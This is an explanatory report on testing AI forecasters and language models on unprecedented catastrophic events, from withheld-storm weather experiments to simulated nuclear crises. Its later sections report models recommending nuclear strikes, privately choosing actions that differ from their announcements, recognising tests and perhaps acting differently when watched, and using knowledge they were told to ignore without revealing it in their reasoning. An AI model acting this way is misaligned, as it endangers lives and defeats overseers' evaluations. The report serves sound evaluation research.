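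Its training data included very low pressures, because winter storms outside the tropics often fall below 988 hectopascals, but these didn't help. Such storms draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water, so the same pressure comes with a different wind pattern. Strong storms from another ocean helped much more. The versions trained without strong storms from just one region predicted strengthening for every Category 5 storm there, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without that region's strong storms did about as well as the one trained on everything.

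The experiment gives little support to the popular suggestion of adding physical laws to the model in cases like this. In a real cyclone, the wind around the centre balances the pressure. The full-data version predicted strong storms fairly well even though its forecasts also broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre.

The experiment covers one AI model and one kind of weather. In a 2024 preprint with the same title, the researchers expected the findings to apply to other extreme events. In the published paper, they still expect the findings to apply to other AI models, but say other kinds of extreme weather need their own tests.

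### Records that nature broke

Another way to test a model on the unseen is to wait for the weather to break records. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds at each place from 1979 to 2017, then tested three AI models on later weather that broke those records. The AI models predicted too few records, underestimated their size, and did worse than HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

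The AI models' errors grew with the margin by which an event broke the record. According to Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly. Earlier studies of single events had mixed results. As Zhang and colleagues noted in a talk on the paper, AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on the Pacific Northwest heatwave that June. A press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) listed possible remedies, including adding simulated extremes to the training data. Hakim and Agrawal's altered hurricanes could be used this way.

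In October 2026, two groups of researchers objected to the comparison. All three AI models give one forecast instead of a range and are trained to minimize squared error. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 38 °C or 44 °C, with equal chances, and the local record is 42 °C. The average, 41 °C, has the smallest expected squared error, so a model trained this way will never forecast a record on such days, even if it has learned the odds perfectly. HRES is a single run of a physical simulation, so its forecast will be near either 38 °C or 44 °C and will sometimes be a record.

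A forecast of the average looks even worse when researchers check it only on record-breaking days. The forecast was 3 degrees too low on the days that reached 44 °C and 3 degrees too high on the others, but this comparison leaves out the others. The apparent error grows as researchers restrict the test to days further above the record, even if the forecast of the average is ideal.

This objection doesn't explain what Sun and colleagues found. FourCastNet also gives one forecast from each starting point, but so does their control, and the control's forecasts reached Category 5.

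### The forecaster's dilemma

People care most about disasters, so they judge forecasters by how they did on the disasters that happened. This rewards anyone who always predicts a disaster, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

In an invented town, five of the next 100 days break the record high of 40 °C. A careful forecaster gives a 50% chance of a record on ten days, including those five, and 0% on the other 90. An alarmist gives 100% every day. On the five record days, the careful forecaster's Brier score is 0.25 and the alarmist's is a perfect 0. Over all 100 days, the careful forecaster scores 0.025 and the alarmist 0.95.

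Scoring every day solves this problem but creates another. If the score covers the full range of temperatures, the many ordinary days swamp the few extreme ones. A threshold-weighted score keeps all the days and counts only the part of each forecast that concerns extremes:

score = ∫ (P(T > z) − o(z))² dz, for z from u upwards.

Here P(T > z) is the forecast chance that the temperature T exceeds z, and o(z) is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The expression inside the integral is a Brier score for the question "will it get hotter than z?", and the integral adds up these scores for every temperature above the threshold u, with lower totals indicating better forecasts.

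We can compare the town's two forecasters by adding up each one's Brier scores for just three temperatures, 40, 41 and 42 °C. On each of the ten risky days, the careful forecaster gives chances of 50%, 30% and 10% of exceeding these temperatures, while the alarmist gives 100% for all three. If a day's high is 41.5 °C, the careful forecaster scores (0.5 − 1)² + (0.3 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.75.

| Highest temperature | Number of days | Careful forecaster, per day | Alarmist, per day |
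|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 °C | 5 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 40 to 41 °C | 2 | 0.35 | 2 |
| 41 to 42 °C | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Above 42 °C | 1 | 1.55 | 0 |

The alarmist scores better on the hottest day but worse on all the others, including the 90 ordinary days. Over the full 100 days, the careful forecaster averages 0.055 and the alarmist 2.91. The score is proper because the threshold comes from past records, so the outcome doesn't affect which days count.

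Someone who forecasts 0% every day would average 0.09, much closer to the careful forecaster than to the alarmist. When extremes are rare, a good score depends mostly on not raising false alarms.

### What the newer forecasts showed

Probabilistic AI models produce many forecasts from the same starting point, so users can estimate the chance of a record. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues compared two of these models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with IFS-ENS, the European centre's set of 50 physics-based forecasts. They tested the models on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than that of IFS-ENS, and GenCast's was 21% better.

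Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, depending on the lead time. For WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9% to 17%. This measure counts only records that happened, so the forecaster's dilemma applies to it. For example, when Wessel and colleagues statistically corrected IFS-ENS for its past errors, it missed only 9% to 16% of records, about as few as WeatherNext 2. But the corrected three-day forecasts predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred, and the corrected system did much worse than both AI models on the Brier score.

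*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI systems with IFS-ENS further past the old records. The threshold was raised in steps, measured in standard deviations of each place's past yearly maxima for the month. For heat two days ahead, the AI systems' threshold-weighted scores were 18% to 34% better than those of IFS-ENS at the old record and 55% to 62% better two standard deviations beyond it. At ten days ahead, they were only 2% to 10% better at the old record.

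The larger gains are based on very little data. In 2022, 5,129 cases broke a heat record, where a case is one map square at one time of day. Only 28 of them exceeded the record by at least two standard deviations, and some of those may be neighbouring squares in the same heatwave.

Most of the gain in heat forecasts also came from fewer false alarms. With the threshold set at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases where no record fell. At the most extreme threshold, its threshold-weighted score was 61% better than that of IFS-ENS, but its forecasts were 18% worse on the 28 extreme cases. The two results differ because IFS-ENS predicted such heat about eight times as often as it happened, while WeatherNext 2 predicted it about two-thirds as often. Avoiding false alarms matters because people stop listening to a system that raises too many, but a model can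 be better at this without being any better at recognising the event.

The cold records are better evidence of that. In the 203 cases that were two standard deviations beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2's average error in the tail was about half that of IFS-ENS. For wind, the AI systems' advantage faded at more extreme thresholds and longer forecast ranges, and the smallest of the four AI systems was worse than IFS-ENS throughout.

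The choice of ground truth mattered a great deal. Because thermometers don't cover the globe, researchers usually score forecasts against one of two reconstructions of the weather. One is ERA5, which many AI models train on. The other is HRES-fc0, the starting state of the European centre's high-resolution forecast. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

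The choice of reconstruction affected how the models ranked. Judged against ERA5, both of Wessel and colleagues' AI models did worse than IFS-ENS on records at midnight Greenwich time. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' tests, three of the AI systems generally did worse than IFS-ENS at the old heat records when the researchers switched from ERA5 to HRES-fc0. They also repeated a version of Zhang and colleagues' comparison for 2020. The three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records with ERA5 as the truth, but this reversed with HRES-fc0 as the truth. Wind was the only variable for which HRES had smaller errors on broken records with both reconstructions.

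Weather stations can help settle such disputes. WeatherNext 2 beat IFS-ENS on heat records measured at 5,778 stations, by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. It still missed about half of those records.

The claim that AI models can't forecast record heat no longer holds up, though one year of data is limited evidence of how much better they are. Strong winds remain a weak point. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues studied 178 tropical cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). The model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast the storm's path better than IFS-ENS for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, but it underestimated peak winds in short- and medium-range forecasts.

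None of these studies removed anything from the training data, so they don't overturn Sun and colleagues' result. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a new local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the model's training data. An afternoon that breaks London's record would be ordinary in Seville, and global training data includes thousands of Seville afternoons. Similarly, the versions of FourCastNet trained without one ocean's strong storms could still learn from another's. Forecasting a new local record is therefore a much easier test than judging a kind of event with no example anywhere.

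### What carries over to war

A nuclear first strike has no example anywhere, so the closest comparison is the version of FourCastNet trained without any strong storms. A warning model trained only on real crises, all of which ended without a first strike, might fail in the same way. It could follow a new crisis accurately for weeks and then predict that tensions will ease, as they did in every crisis it learned from. Its good record on ordinary crises would hide the problem.

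Developers could run a withheld-event test on conventional attacks meant to disarm an opponent, such as Japan's attacks on Port Arthur in 1904 and Pearl Harbor in 1941, and Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in 1967. They would train one model on data with all such attacks removed, and a control on data with the same number of other outbreaks of war removed instead. Both models would then judge the weeks before each attack, mixed with equally tense weeks that passed without one. Testing only on the weeks before attacks would bring back the forecaster's dilemma, and a system like RYAN, which kept signaling danger for years, would score very well.

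The small number of cases is a difficulty. If a model recognised all five attacks in a test, its true success rate could still be as low as 55%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Sun and colleagues had only 20 storms, but each was a separate physical system that obeyed the same laws.

It's also hard to say which cases are closely related. Sun and colleagues could use a cutoff of 988 hectopascals, but there is no similar measure of how much one attack resembles another. If a developer removes Pearl Harbor but leaves in Port Arthur, where Japan also opened a war with a surprise attack on a fleet in harbour, the test only shows whether the model can apply what it learned from one case to a very similar one.

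The hardest question is how much a conventional disarming attack has in common with a nuclear one. It may be like a strong storm in another ocean, since in both cases the attacker wants to destroy weapons before the other side can use them. Or it may be like a winter storm with the same low pressure but different causes. A leader planning a nuclear first strike would have to fear that a few surviving weapons could destroy cities within the hour, and might behave quite differently from Israel's leaders in 1967, who faced no such threat from surviving Egyptian aircraft.

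A model that failed the test on conventional attacks would be a poor choice for judging nuclear ones. Passing would be weaker evidence that a model can judge nuclear attacks, because the step from conventional to nuclear attacks may be larger than any step in the test.

### Language models that stop at a date

Removing an event is fairly easy when the training data are rows in a table. Removing an event like Pearl Harbor from a language model's training text is close to impossible, because novels, speeches and film reviews all mention it. Researchers can instead leave out everything written after a certain date and ask the model about later events.

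To test judgement, researchers would give the model the news up to the eve of an event that was then unprecedented and ask for its probability. If they asked only about events that happened, the choice of questions would reveal the answers. For example, they would ask a model trained on text up to 1930 about an atomic bomb because they know that one was later built. The questions would therefore also have to include things that people feared but that never happened, such as gas attacks on British cities in the Second World War.

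Several such models now exist, but researchers have mostly given them a simpler test. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on English text from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable the wording was under the model. The average improbability rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

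In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues report a similar rise for TypewriterLM, whose training text stops in 1913. An ordinary modern model showed no such rise on the same 2,344 events.

These results show that the cutoffs mostly work. They provide little evidence of foresight, because a model with a 1930 cutoff would assign a low probability to a description of a satellite launch based on its vocabulary alone. Both teams leave real forecasting tests to later work, so there is still no result on how well such a model judges events that were unprecedented at its cutoff.

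The main danger in such a test would be later facts leaking into the training data. Old books often carry later library stamps and new introductions, and the software that turns scanned pages into text can insert modern facts. An earlier, smaller version of talkie clearly had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the released version has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie described a second world war as unlikely, but this can't count as a forecast made in ignorance because the model's training included those details.

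Training a model to hold a conversation can give it more knowledge of later events, because developers usually use modern models to write or grade the examples. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues tried to prevent this by accepting only answers that used words from the old source text, plus a few common function words. TypewriterLM still gave correct information about roughly seven of the 1,168 later events they asked about (0.6%). They traced two of the leaks, on the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications that the library had dated by their first issue.

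That low rate is only partly reassuring. By the same standard, the model gave correct information about only 20% of the events before 1913, which it was supposed to know. It may therefore contain leaked facts that the questions failed to bring out. A single leaked sentence about Hiroshima could spoil a test on the first use of nuclear weapons.

These models are also weak. TypewriterLM answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, against 77% for a smaller modern model. If it failed to foresee a war, it might be because it couldn't follow the news reports. Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin of talkie with the same design and amount of computing, which could serve as a rough control. But its training text differs from talkie's in style and quality as well as date, so the comparison is less clean than Sun and colleagues' control.

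Later cutoffs leave much more text to train on. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models with a cutoff for each year, trained on up to a trillion word fragments. They handle language almost as well as ordinary models of similar size. The paper tests them on predicting investment returns, but researchers could also ask a model whose training text stops at the end of 2000 about attacks with hijacked airliners.

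Telling a modern model to ignore what it knows doesn't work, although it would be far cheaper. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions from forecasting tournaments. Some had answers in the training data, and others concerned events too recent for any of the models to know. The models scored better on the first group. When the researchers told them to use only information from before 2023, 52% of that advantage remained. In politics and geopolitics, the subjects closest to nuclear crises, two-thirds of it remained.

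Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose the problem either. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned a later fact, yet they kept a larger advantage than the others. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites similar results from economics, where models recalled past figures even after being told to respect a cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge may run a few months past the cutoff its maker states, and recommends using the release date as the limit instead.

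The safest test uses events that happen after the model's release. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) came close to this in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, testing models on the Middle East war that began in February 2026, after the models' training had ended. At 11 points in the war's first days, they gave the models the news published by then and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. On 27 February, the day before the American and Israeli strikes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced an argument that the military build-up had become hard to reverse. GPT-5.4 put more weight on reports of progress in the Geneva talks.

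The models couldn't have used hindsight there, but American and Israeli strikes on Iran weren't unprecedented, since both countries had bombed it in June 2025. One question did concern the use of nuclear weapons in the war, which had no close precedent. The models generally rated it highly unlikely and rated nuclear threats as more plausible. No nuclear weapon had been used by the time Li, Li and Zhou wrote, but a model that answered "unlikely" to every question about nuclear war would have done just as well.

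## Testing what language models choose in simulated nuclear crises

A model that forecasts well could still give dangerous advice. Researchers therefore put language models in charge of invented countries, or ask them to advise real ones, and record what they choose.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the earliest such experiments. In each game, one model played eight countries at once for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. When the game began peacefully, GPT-3.5 chose a nuclear attack in about 0.2% of its actions. The eight countries together took nearly 600 actions per game, so this came to about one nuclear attack per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose one, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training did in about 7% of its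 actions.

### Twenty-one games between AI leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself. One side led Alpha, which had more nuclear weapons, and the other led Beta, which had a much larger army. Payne based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

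Every turn had three phases. The model first assessed the crisis, its opponent's honesty and its own skill at forecasting. It then predicted the opponent's next action and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, it announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so each model had to anticipate its opponent's choice.

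The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from the work of the American strategist Herman Kahn. They read a description of each option but couldn't see the number Payne had given it. Eight concessions had negative numbers, down to −95 for complete surrender. A return to pre-crisis positions was 0, conventional pressure and war ranged from 3 to 100, and nuclear signals and threats ranged from 125 to 350. A tactical nuclear strike on a military target was 450. The highest option, at 1,000, was a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and other cities.

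Any action at 125 or above also carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that moved it up by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

At least one side reached 450 or higher in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going above 125. The 95% figure probably slightly overstates what Payne calls near-universal tactical nuclear use, because the options at 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities, not attacks. Payne mentions three cases in which a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those cases came from three different games and nobody used one later, only 17 games (81%) had real nuclear use. Accidents could also have raised the count of 20, since a three-step accident turns moving nuclear weapons forward (175) into firing one (450).

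All-out nuclear attacks on cities were rare. GPT-5.2 launched two by accident, after choosing 725 in one game and 950 in another. Gemini launched the only deliberate one, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which its briefing warned of an imminent enemy strike. Payne didn't describe any option as an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons, so the games are better evidence about willingness to use nuclear weapons in general than about first strikes.

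No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory option the models chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, in about 7% of decisions.

The models' forecasts of each other were mixed:

| Model | Average error, in ladder points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
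| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

These scores depend heavily on how Payne spaced the ladder. Limited border probing is 50 and all-out conventional war is 100, so a model that predicted the first when its opponent chose the second was off by only 50 points. Mistaking a single tactical strike for the next step up, an attack on a base in the enemy's homeland, counts as an error of 125. A model could predict most turns well and still fail on the few that mattered. Near the end of one game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack just before GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes.

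The models also commented on their own forecasting. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that it could recognise uncertainty but hadn't turned this into better predictions. The remark was accurate but didn't change how it played. Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, and on the same turn threatened to destroy the enemy's cities. A few apt remarks don't show that a model's self-ratings track its accuracy. A researcher would have to compare the ratings with the prediction errors turn by turn to test that.

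### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* reports very different results from tests of eight models on 151 scenarios. Two specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios, 76 of which are about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding optional sentences. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

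In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Some situations are extreme, such as one in which an enemy's conventional strikes have already destroyed half of the state's nuclear arsenal. Yet even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose nuclear use most often, did so in only 1.9% of its escalation answers. GPT-5.2 did so in less than 0.01%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu.

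The models often changed their choice when the researchers repeated a prompt. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Even a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give five matching answers on only 44% of prompts. But that model would give at least four matching answers on 84% of prompts, while the tested models did so on 67%. So the models nearly always gave the same answer on some prompts and split almost evenly between answers on others. On 24% of prompts, the same model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices.

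Which state the models were advising mattered even more. On average, the eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 10% of their answers when advising the United States and 31% when advising North Korea. For GLM, the share rose from 13% to 55%.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) let models answer in their own words, which is useful because multiple choice could hide or create disagreement. They gave five models a version of the Taiwan Strait game that Lamparth and colleagues had used to compare models with human experts. Each model wrote 20 recommendations from the same prompt, and a program scored how much each pair differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones.

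To interpret the scores, the researchers altered ordinary texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping most of the wording gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 as the point where two texts differ in substance. All five models' recommendations differed by more than rewording could explain, and GPT-4 was the least consistent. The score doesn't measure whether the differences were dangerous, since two recommendations could differ completely and both be peaceful.

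### Why one study finds nuclear use nearly everywhere

Payne's 95% is a share of games, whereas the benchmark's figures are shares of answers. The 329 turns had two players each, which makes about 31 decisions per game. Suppose that models choose nuclear use in 2% of decisions, slightly more than the benchmark's highest rate, and that each decision is independent. The chance of at least one nuclear attack in a game is then

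1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47.

If decisions are independent, a 2% attack rate per decision would lead to at least one attack in about 47% of games, not 95%. Reaching 95% would take a rate of about 9% per decision. If one side's attack tends to provoke another, the share would be lower than 47%, because the same number of attacks would occur in fewer games.

In Payne's games, models chose 450 or higher in roughly 4% to 11% of decisions, or between 28 and 70 out of 658. The range is wide because one of his counts gives 28 such choices but includes only those followed by a later turn. The last turn of each game could add at most two more. Even the low end is twice the benchmark's highest rate for nuclear use.

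The two studies tested mostly different model versions, which might explain some of the gap, but both tested GPT-5.2. At the benchmark's rate of less than 0.01%, GPT-5.2 would use nuclear weapons in fewer than one in 600 of Payne's games, but it reached 450 or higher in 64% of them.

In a third test, reported in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models, again including GPT-5.2, for a single move in the last round of a ten-round game. Each model advises Alpha, which has armed its nuclear weapons. Its opponent, Beta, has none and can't retaliate. In the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect to win, and launching guarantees it.

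| Test | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* | One question with five options and no winner | Less than 0.01% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A long contest for territory | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | A contest that ended on a set turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One final move, with orders to win | 93% to 100% of answers |

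The rows for Payne's games count every action at 450 or above, including threats against cities. Even so, the same model went from almost never choosing nuclear use to almost always choosing it, so the difference must come largely from the tests.

The aim of the game probably explains much of the difference, because the benchmark doesn't keep score. In Payne's games, whichever model took the more forceful action on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won outright. Casualties didn't count towards victory. Under these rules, a model that conceded anything would lose territory, which may explain why no model ever did.

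GPT-5.2 acted much more forcefully in games with a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In the last turn of a contest over mineral rights, its output described the alternative to nuclear use as "certain strategic defeat". Deadlines hardly changed the average force of Claude's and Gemini's actions, so time pressure did not affect all language models this way.

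Payne notes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. Two of the four scenarios with deadlines also warned the players that they faced destruction. One briefing stated that "success requires decisive nuclear action". But the mineral dispute, a winner-takes-all contest with a deadline, carried no such warning, and GPT-5.2 still reached 450 or higher in both of its games there.

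Alarming wording had less effect in the benchmark. The researchers added one sentence saying the crisis threatened the state's survival and another raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike. Together, these sentences increased the share of nuclear threats and use by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no statistically significant effect on the other five models. The sentences were milder than Payne's briefings, but their effect was far too small to account for the gap.

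The number of options doesn't explain the difference either. Six of the 30 options on Payne's ladder are at 450 or higher, and one of the benchmark's five is nuclear use, so a model choosing at random would pick one of these 20% of the time in both tests. The steps between options might matter more. On Payne's ladder, a limited strike on a military target is only one step above a nuclear threat, while the benchmark has no option between a threat and nuclear use.

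The benchmark's short list of options doesn't seem to have kept models from proposing other kinds of nuclear attack. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and in 39% of the others. Only one of the 40 alternatives the models proposed had any nuclear element.

Payne's models also saw the history of earlier turns, while each benchmark question starts afresh. By turn 12, a model had read a record of threats, broken promises and lost territory, much of it the result of its own choices. Nobody has yet varied the score, the deadline, the options and the history one at a time, so we can't say how much of the gap each one causes.

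### Training texts, goals and prompts

Researchers also disagree about why language models escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggested that the training texts might be the cause, because scholars of international relations have written more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. Panda and Reddie made a similar argument about the literature on deterrence.

Training texts alone can't explain the GPT-5.2 results, because the model was trained on the same texts before every test. But different prompts could still bring out different arguments from those texts. Touchent's main experiment gives this idea some support. When Alpha was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. When neither side was ahead, the figures were 93% and 17%.

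Touchent then kept the prompt in English and changed only the language Sonnet had to reason in. With Alpha well ahead, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral consequences and millions of lives, although the prompt contained no moral language.

Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons with their victims much more strongly than English texts do. This is plausible, but French prompts also cut Sonnet's launches to zero when Alpha was winning, and France, unlike Japan, has never been attacked with nuclear weapons. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of the prompt's language.

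League and Dawson propose that escalation comes from the game's goals rather than the model. In their border-dispute games, telling one side to settle the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear attacks, but giving it extra tactical nuclear weapons didn't.

The contrast is suggestive, but League and Dawson say that a few runs of each version can't distinguish their explanation from the one based on training texts. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways, because players both wrote their own moves and chose their own goals.

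A better experiment would have four versions, with and without an assigned goal, and with and without a menu of actions. Running each version a hundred times with several models would show how much the goal, the menu, and the choice of model each contribute to escalation.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, blamed much of the escalation on careless use. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. Asking the model to write about ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced its average escalation score by 57%, and it launched no nuclear attacks. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risks reduced the score by 28%.

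They also lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, from 1 to nearly 0. This cut the score by 48%. Lowering the temperature probably works when violence is one of the model's less likely answers. If a nuclear strike were its most likely answer, as it was for GPT-5.2 in Touchent's game, a lower temperature would make a strike even more likely.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support this only weakly, since they tested one small model in one scenario, with ten runs of each version. They also didn't measure whether the calmer advice better served the country's goals. If asking for de-escalation in the prompt makes a model peaceful, asking it to win could just as easily make it aggressive.

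### When a model knows it is a test

A model may choose differently if it recognises that a crisis is simulated. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation. It is doubtful that the models believed this, since the countries had names like Red and Purple. Touchent's prompt called the task an academic simulation.

Presenting the decision as a game clearly had some effect on the models' responses. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine answered when the same decision was a move in a board game, and Sonnet often chose to launch.

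Other research suggests that models are fairly good at spotting tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the real test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In the 2026 PIMMUR study of simulated societies, recent models identified the purpose of an experiment 65% of the time. Neither study covered simulated nuclear crises, whose invented countries and numbered options may make them even easier to recognize as tests.

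It's unclear which way a model's recognition that the crisis is simulated biases the results. A model may hold back if it infers that safety researchers are watching, or launch if it treats the crisis as a board game in which nobody will die. Recognition could also explain part of the gap between the two main studies, since the benchmark names real states and Payne's study uses invented ones.

Researchers could run each scenario with real and invented names, and with and without a statement that it is an exercise, to see how much a model's choices depend on whether it treats the crisis as real. They could also ask the model afterwards whether it took the crisis to be real, though asking might suggest that it wasn't. Every version would still be a test, so the results couldn't show what the model would do in a real crisis.

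### Measuring without a correct answer

Nobody knows the right choice in most of these scenarios, so researchers can't grade the answers as right or wrong. They can still measure whether a model gives the same answer when a scenario is repeated, and whether its answer responds to important changes in the scenario but not to unimportant ones.

Repeatability is the easiest to measure, and it affects how much weight a single answer deserves. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear answers. An official who got a nuclear threat from DeepSeek would often have got a milder answer by asking again. But repeatable answers aren't necessarily safe. Gemini was the most repeatable model on escalation, with five matching answers on 72% of prompts, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

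To test whether irrelevant changes affected the models' choices, the benchmark shuffled the options on every run. In the escalation scenarios, models picked each of the five positions between 17% and 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected if order didn't matter. Order mattered more when there were only two options. In the arms control scenarios, Llama picked whichever option came second 65% of the time.

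Shrivastava and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all the randomness from a model's answers, and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most models, the rewording could change the recommendations more than random sampling did. At temperature zero, a model may therefore look consistent only because everyone uses the same prompt. In Touchent's game, telling Sonnet to reason in English, which it was presumably doing anyway, raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%.

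It can be difficult for testers to decide in advance which changes are irrelevant. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so advice to Pakistan might reasonably differ from advice to India. In a sample of answers about China, a quarter mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. GLM's jump from 13% for the United States to 55% for North Korea could reflect a real difference in strategy, or only the way people write about North Korea. The benchmark results don't show which.

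Touchent's scenarios vary whether launching achieves anything, which plainly should affect the decision. With an English prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when that was the only way to win, and in none when the sides were level or Alpha was ahead. GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when Alpha was certain to win without launching. Opus's 90% launch rate is not reassuring, but its choice did depend on the situation.

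Changing facts that should affect the answer catches a model that answers "wait" to everything, which would score perfectly on repeatability and on ignoring irrelevant changes. For a model that judges warnings of an attack, the most useful fact to change is the evidence. The tester could report the same alarm from one sensor and then from two independent ones, or add that the sensor has given three false alarms that month. How far the model's advice should move depends on the base rate of attacks, which nobody knows. But the model should never trust an alarm less because a second sensor reports it too, or more because the sensor has given false alarms.

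## Estimating how often a model would choose a catastrophic action

A tester can estimate how often a language model would recommend a nuclear first strike by giving it one crisis briefing a thousand times, or a thousand different briefings, and counting the strike recommendations. The probability of a real attack can't be measured this way, because nobody can rerun history. An acceptable rate for the model would be very low, and low rates take a great many runs to measure.

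### Plain sampling

Suppose a tester runs a model on 10,000 briefings drawn at random from a large collection, and it never recommends a strike. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate at which it recommends strikes is about 0.03%. If officials then use the model on 50,000 similar briefings, that bound allows about 15 strike recommendations. Lowering that number to one would take 150,000 test runs without a strike recommendation. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) argues that events too rare to appear in development are likely to appear in use, because people use these models so much.

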